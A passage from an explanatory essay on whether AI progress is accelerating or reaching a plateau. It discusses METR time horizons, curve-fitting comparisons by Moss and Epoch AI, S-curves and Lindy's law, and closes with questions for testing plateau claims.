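| 6 | 39 | 64 | 64 |
| 8 | 72 | 250 | 256 |
| 12 | 98 | 2,906 | 4,096 |

METR (2026) puts the error in its time horizons at roughly a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models. If every measurement had errors that large, these curves would be difficult to tell apart before about period 6, when the lowest is already at 39% of its ceiling.

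METR's reply works against confident exponential forecasts too. If the data can't locate a ceiling, they can't rule out a fairly close one. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four shapes of growth to METR's results and found that all four described the past about equally well. Their forecasts for the 50% time horizon differed by years:

| Shape of growth in ability | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
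|---|---|---|
| Straight line, which makes the horizon exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levels off | Almost never | Almost never |

A METR researcher replied that results going back to 2019 would probably favour the straight line or a slightly faster power law. When Moss added the older data, the four shapes still fitted about equally well.

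### Epoch's test for acceleration

A better way to compare curves is to hide the later data and see which curve predicts them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this with four metrics: its capability index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from a machine-learning test called WeirdML V2. It compared eight shapes:

| Shape | How the metric grows |
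|---|---|
| One straight line | At a constant rate |
| Separate lines for reasoning and other models | With a possible jump and a new rate |
| One line, or two joined at a break | With at most one change of rate |
| Straight line with a logarithmic term | Speeding up slightly |
| Quadratic | Speeding up steadily |
| Power law | Speeding up, by an amount that depends on the exponent |
| Exponential | By a growing amount each year |
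| Hyperbolic | Towards infinity at a fixed date |

The procedure was as follows:

1. Fit each shape to the models released before a cut-off date.
2. Measure how far its predictions miss over the next six months.
3. Move the cut-off forward by one observation and repeat.
4. Compare the average errors, and check whether leaving out a few observations changes the winner.

The capability index, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Separate lines for reasoning and other models fit best across the three. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating shapes fit nearly as well, so Epoch couldn't determine a precise growth rate. Epoch used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line meant exponential growth and acceleration meant faster than exponential growth.

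WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its scores best. The test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and provides no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers haven't trained their models for such conditions. The test also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

The three metrics that sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning, so Epoch warns that the acceleration may not extend to other kinds of work. Some of the acceleration may also come from the tests, because many new benchmarks that reward long reasoning appeared at about the same time as reasoning models, and an index that adds such benchmarks will favour the models built for them.

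None of the eight shapes the test compared levels off, so it could detect a change of pace but couldn't have picked an S-curve, even if one would have predicted best. The test is good evidence that progress sped up after 2024 on three metrics, but it gives little evidence of how long the faster pace will last.

### When a rising curve misleads

An open-ended quantity can grow quickly until shortly before it stops. On an S-curve, the growth rate depends on how much of the ceiling is left:

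growth rate = initial rate × (1 − current level ÷ ceiling)

At a tenth of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 90% of its initial value. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a steady exponential would grow by the remaining factor of ten in a year. So a ceiling could be about a year away at the current pace even though it has slowed growth by 10%, far too little to notice in METR's data.

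The blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* answers that people who expect an exponential to flatten usually expect it too soon. Forecasters predicted year after year that solar installations would level off, and they kept growing. When nobody understands what drives a trend, the post recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted already. For a trend that is *t* years old:

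chance of lasting another *x* years = *t* ÷ (*t* + *x*)

Counting from 2019, the AI trend was seven years old in 2026, so the rule gave it a 78% chance of lasting another two years. But the result depends on the starting date, and counting from the first reasoning model in September 2024, the chance was less than half. In 2004, after processor clock frequency had been growing for 33 years, the rule would have given that growth a 94% chance of continuing for two more, just as overheating was ending it. The post itself says that understanding the cause of a trend is better than relying on the rule.

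A new method can also produce a burst of growth that can't continue at the same pace. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute for pretraining and 1 for reinforcement learning. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total from 101 to 110. A second tenfold increase raises it to 200, and a third raises it to 1,100. If each tenfold increase brings the same improvement, the first two improvements take 99 additional units combined, and the third takes 900. Some of the acceleration since 2024 may have come from early increases of this kind, which required relatively little compute.

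The choice of scale can also make progress look explosive. The table compares two Claude models released less than three months apart, again on the assumption that the odds of success halve when the task length doubles.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 4 hours 50 minutes | 12 hours | 2.5 times |
| Success on 8-hour tasks | 38% | 60% | 22 points |
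| Success on 1-hour tasks | 83% | 92% | 9 points |

The time horizon is the right measure for someone who wants to hand over the longest possible job, but a writer who picks it because 2.5 times sounds more dramatic than 9 points has chosen poorly. Fithian also calculated ability scores directly from the models' successes and failures. After rescaling, the scores matched the logarithm of METR's horizons almost perfectly, so an exponential curve in hours is close to a straight line in ability. Both are equally accurate, and a writer who shows only one should explain why it suits the question.

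Models may also improve faster on tests than in ordinary work. According to Naam, the length of task that models could complete 80% of the time in OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. This makes METR's tasks a poor basis for predicting when a company can replace its engineers, though it doesn't show that they are bad measures of the skills they test.

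### When a flat curve is good evidence

A flat curve sometimes reflects a real limit. The efficiency record for plain silicon solar cells is rising slowly, and physicists have independently calculated a ceiling just above the current record. Processor clock frequency has barely risen since 2004, although buyers wanted faster processors, and engineers can explain how heat prevents higher frequencies. In both cases, people kept trying to improve the technology, and there is evidence for the limit besides the curve.

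Suppose an AI developer increases the compute for reinforcement learning tenfold, three times in a row, and the model's score on a set of difficult programming tasks goes from 40% to 41%, then 40%, then 41%. People can solve all the tasks, so the ceiling is 100%. Two other companies get the same result. This would be strong evidence that adding reinforcement learning compute had stopped improving performance on such tasks. If new training data and longer reasoning also failed to help, and scores in other fields went flat too, it would be reasonable to speak of a plateau in AI as a whole.

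Even then, the limit might apply only to current methods, as the silicon limit applies only to one design of solar cell. A researcher could defend the claim that current methods have reached their limit without predicting that nobody will find better ones.

### Questions to ask

These questions cover most of what can go wrong in a claim that AI has reached a plateau:

1. Which number went flat, and for how long compared with the usual gap between improvements?
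2. How much higher could it have gone?
3. Did developers keep increasing their compute and effort in the meantime?
4. Would the curve look flat on another reasonable scale?
5. Which ways of improving AI does the number miss?
6. What caused the flattening, and why should the cause last?

A recent claim to try them on is the finding of Stanford's hundred-year study of AI, relayed by Constantin, that scaling is hitting limits.

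The number could be any of Ord's three quantities. OpenAI's pretraining loss is not flat, and its floor is unknown. Compute growth has slowed, but the capacity of newly added AI chips still grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Bogaart and colleagues' figures. That growth would curve steeply upward on a linear chart and form a straight line on a logarithmic one.

The value of scaling is the hardest to judge, because it depends on what the buyer wants. Constantin's headline quotes the view that AI "is not yet paying its way", which is a claim about money. Narayanan and colleagues argue that new products lag far behind new abilities, and adoption lags further still. They compare AI to the web, which had most of its basic technology by the mid-1990s but took another one or two decades to reach its potential. Disappointing revenue could therefore reflect slow adoption as easily as weak models.

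A measure of scaling alone also misses better training methods, reinforcement learning on existing models and longer reasoning, which drove much of the progress after 2024. If the curve is flat because good text is scarce, the shortage could last for years, while a shortage of chips or electricity would ease as companies build more factories and power stations. The finding is plausible if it means that extra compute has become harder to add and brings smaller benefits. It doesn't support the claim of a plateau in AI, because the time horizon was still doubling every few months when the study came out.
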